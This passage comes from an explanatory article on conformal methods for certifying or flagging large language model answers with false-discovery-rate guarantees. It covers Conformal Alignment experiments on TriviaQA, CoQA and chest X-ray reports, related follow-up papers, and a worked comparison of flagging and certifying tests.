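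Gui and colleagues prove that the expected share of bad answers among the certified ones is at most α. This holds for any model and any predictor, provided that each new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, given the rest of the batch, and that no two predictions tie. Like the basic guarantee of the Bates procedure, the bound holds on average over calibration sets and batches.

No p-value can be larger than the share of bad answers in the calibration set (plus a small correction). If 20% of the calibration answers are bad and the target is above that, BH correctly certifies the entire batch.

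### Results on questions and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and 7,700 CoQA questions, with answers from OPT-13B (released in 2022) and Llama-2-13B-chat (2023). The predictor used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true and measures of disagreement among 20 answers, similar to the scores in the hallucination test. Each experiment used 500 new questions, and the researchers repeated it 500 times.

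The average share of certified answers that were bad stayed within the target throughout. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, the method certified about half of Llama-2's good answers but almost none of OPT's. Half of OPT's answers were bad, compared with at most a quarter of Llama-2's, so a set of answers that is 95% good is much harder to assemble for OPT.

They also tried asking the model itself, trusting an answer if the model gave it a probability of at least 1 − α of being true. The models were overconfident, so the share of bad answers exceeded the target. This baseline also found fewer of the good answers. When they trained the predictor on one feature at a time, the model's self-assessment was among the least useful features for OPT. The best features for both models came from simple word overlap between the 20 answers.

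A few hundred labelled examples were enough for good power. The researchers used 20% of them to tune the features, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration. Very small sets limit BH, however, because few calibration examples can't produce very small p-values. With 100 labelled answers, only 30 remain for calibration, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. At a 5% target, BH can then certify either none of 500 answers or at least 323. With 2,000 labelled answers, that minimum falls to 17.

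In the second application, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report counted as good if it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, according to a program that extracts findings from text. The share of bad reports among the certified ones again stayed within the target, but power was lower than for the questions. In one example, the model described a normal-sized heart as substantially enlarged. The report's predicted quality was 0.19, below the cut-off of 0.59, so the method did not certify it.

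The value of a limit on bad reports depends on how "bad" is defined. Under the 12-of-14 rule, a report that misses a collapsed lung can count as good. Gui and colleagues note that the program's verdicts can differ from human judgement, and they suggest using human labels.

ROUGE-L labels have similar problems, and both papers use them with a threshold of 0.3. When given a TriviaQA question about the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*, Llama-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub". This is right, but it counts as bad because the words don't match the reference answer, "KitKat". ROUGE-L can also count wrong answers as good, which is more dangerous. For example, "He was born in 1912" and "He was born in 1921" share four of five words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.8, which is above the threshold.

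In 2023, Quach and colleagues proposed a different approach that returns a set of answers likely to contain an acceptable one. When Gui and colleagues tried it on TriviaQA, more than 40% of the sets had at least four distinct answers, leaving the user to work out which one was right.

### Later versions

Conformal Alignment needs a complete batch, but a chatbot has to answer each question as it comes. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts it to a stream and lets the system withdraw earlier acceptances. With 400 calibration questions and 200 test questions, the average share of bad answers stayed below the target at every point in the stream. The feedback method of Lu and colleagues also has a version for this task, which updates its calibration set of bad answers whenever someone checks an answer.

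Other systems use one fixed cut-off for all future answers. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), COIN uses upper confidence bounds to control the error rate among accepted answers with high probability, and a newer method, LEC, reaches a less conservative cut-off by using expected values. This error rate is the expected number of bad accepted answers divided by the expected number of accepted answers. The FDR is the average, over batches, of the fraction of accepted answers that are bad. The two are usually close in large batches, but if every answer is bad, the error rate is 100% whenever the system has any chance of accepting an answer.

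Several papers try to get more power or a stronger guarantee from the same labels. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the p-values of conformal selection are too conservative and proposes a version based on likelihood ratios. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), which deals with models that label data, compares each new item only with the bad calibration items. In the example above, this gives a p-value of 60/200 = 0.30 instead of 0.06. The larger p-value is valid for each bad item individually, but plain BH would reject far fewer hypotheses with it. Multiplying it by the share of bad items, 0.2, brings it back to 0.06, so a correction that estimates this share can recover the lost power.

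The guarantee weakens if the labels are estimates. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) extends the method to predictions of how much a treatment helps a patient. Because nobody can observe this effect directly, the paper uses proxies in place of the true labels, and its FDR control holds only in the limit of large samples.

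Questions can also come in groups. CoQA has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get all of them wrong. The experiments avoided this problem by drawing calibration and test questions at random from one pool. The problem remains for questions about a new passage, which resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) extends conformal selection to grouped data. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) uses e-values to let the user choose the error level after seeing the data.

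### A thousand answers, two hundred of them wrong

The two null hypotheses lead to different decisions even with the same score. Suppose a disagreement score is standard normal for good answers, and normal with mean 1.8 and the same variance for wrong ones. The flagging test has a false alarm rate of 10% and catches 70% of wrong answers, close to the CoQA results above. The certifying test has an FDR target of 5% and plenty of calibration data. The table gives expected values for 1,000 answers from each of two models, one that gets 200 wrong and one that gets 500 wrong.

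| Wrong answers | Test | Good answers held back | Wrong answers let through | Wrong share of those let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Flagging, 10% | 80 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 7.7% |
| 200 | Certifying, 5% | 161 of 800 | 34 of 200 | 5% |
| 500 | Flagging, 10% | 50 of 500 | 151 of 500 | 25% |
| 500 | Certifying, 5% | 293 of 500 | 11 of 500 | 5% |

The flagging test holds back 10% of good answers from each model, as guaranteed, but a quarter of the answers it lets through from the worse model are wrong. The certifying test is much stricter with the worse model and holds back more than half of that model's good answers.

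The percentages are not comparable between the tests. If the certifying test also ran at 10%, it could certify 840 of the first model's answers, and a tenth of those could be wrong. It would then let through 84 of the model's 200 wrong answers, more than the flagging test does.

When a model makes many mistakes, any method that certifies its answers must withhold some of them. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a set that is at least 95% correct can contain at most 842 answers, made up of all 800 correct ones and 42 wrong ones. The method must therefore withhold at least 158 answers, even with a perfect score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of structured outputs, such as JSON, that a system must withhold.

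Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FactTest*, also start by assuming that the answer is wrong, but they limit the probability that a wrong answer passes as truthful. At a limit of 10%, such a test would let through 20 of the first model's 200 wrong answers, along with 558 good ones. With the worse model, it would let through 50 wrong answers and only 349 good ones, so one in eight passing answers would be wrong.

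### Which test for which use?

When the score is useless, a flagging test at the 10% level accepts 90% of the wrong answers, because it accepts an answer unless there is evidence against it. A certifying test accepts almost no answers, unless the model's overall error rate is already near or below the target.

A certifying test therefore suits answers that people will act on without checking, such as X-ray reports that go straight to a doctor, but someone has to deal with the answers it holds back. A flagging test suits a general assistant whose answers are mostly right and whose users would soon ignore a warning that appeared too often. A flagging test can also assess each prompt as it arrives, whereas Conformal Alignment in its basic form needs a batch.

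If the aim is to send suspicious answers to human reviewers, neither limit is quite right. In the first row of the table, the flagging test sends 220 answers to review, and 80 of them, or 36%, are good. Jin and Candès point out that reversing the sign of the outcome in conformal selection limits the share of good answers among the flagged ones. With the same score and a 10% target, this version would flag about 57 answers, of which 6 would be good. Reviewers would spend little time on good answers, but they would see only 52 of the 200 wrong ones.

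Both methods need reference questions with known answers. The hallucination test calibrates only on prompts that the model answers correctly, but finding them requires labelling the others too. In the experiments, between 2,500 and 3,700 prompts per dataset passed the 18-of-20 rule, out of 7,983 in CoQA and 9,960 in TriviaQA. A calibration set of 1,000 therefore requires between 2,200 and 4,000 labelled questions, and the 5,000 prompts that satisfy the theorem require several times as many. Conformal Alignment did well with 500 labelled answers in total, since it also learns from the bad ones.

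However, Conformal Alignment's guarantee is more fragile because it uses the bad answers. The flagging test's limit depends only on the correctly answered prompts. It still holds if users start asking harder questions or the model starts making new kinds of mistakes, as long as the prompts the model answers correctly look the same as before. The certifying test's limit also requires mistakes to be as common and as easy to recognise as they were in the calibration set.

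Suppose 20% of the calibration answers are wrong but 50% of the new ones are, while the score distributions for good answers and for wrong answers each stay the same. The certifying test then underestimates the number of wrong answers by a factor of 2.5, so with a 5% target, 12.5% of the answers it certifies are wrong.
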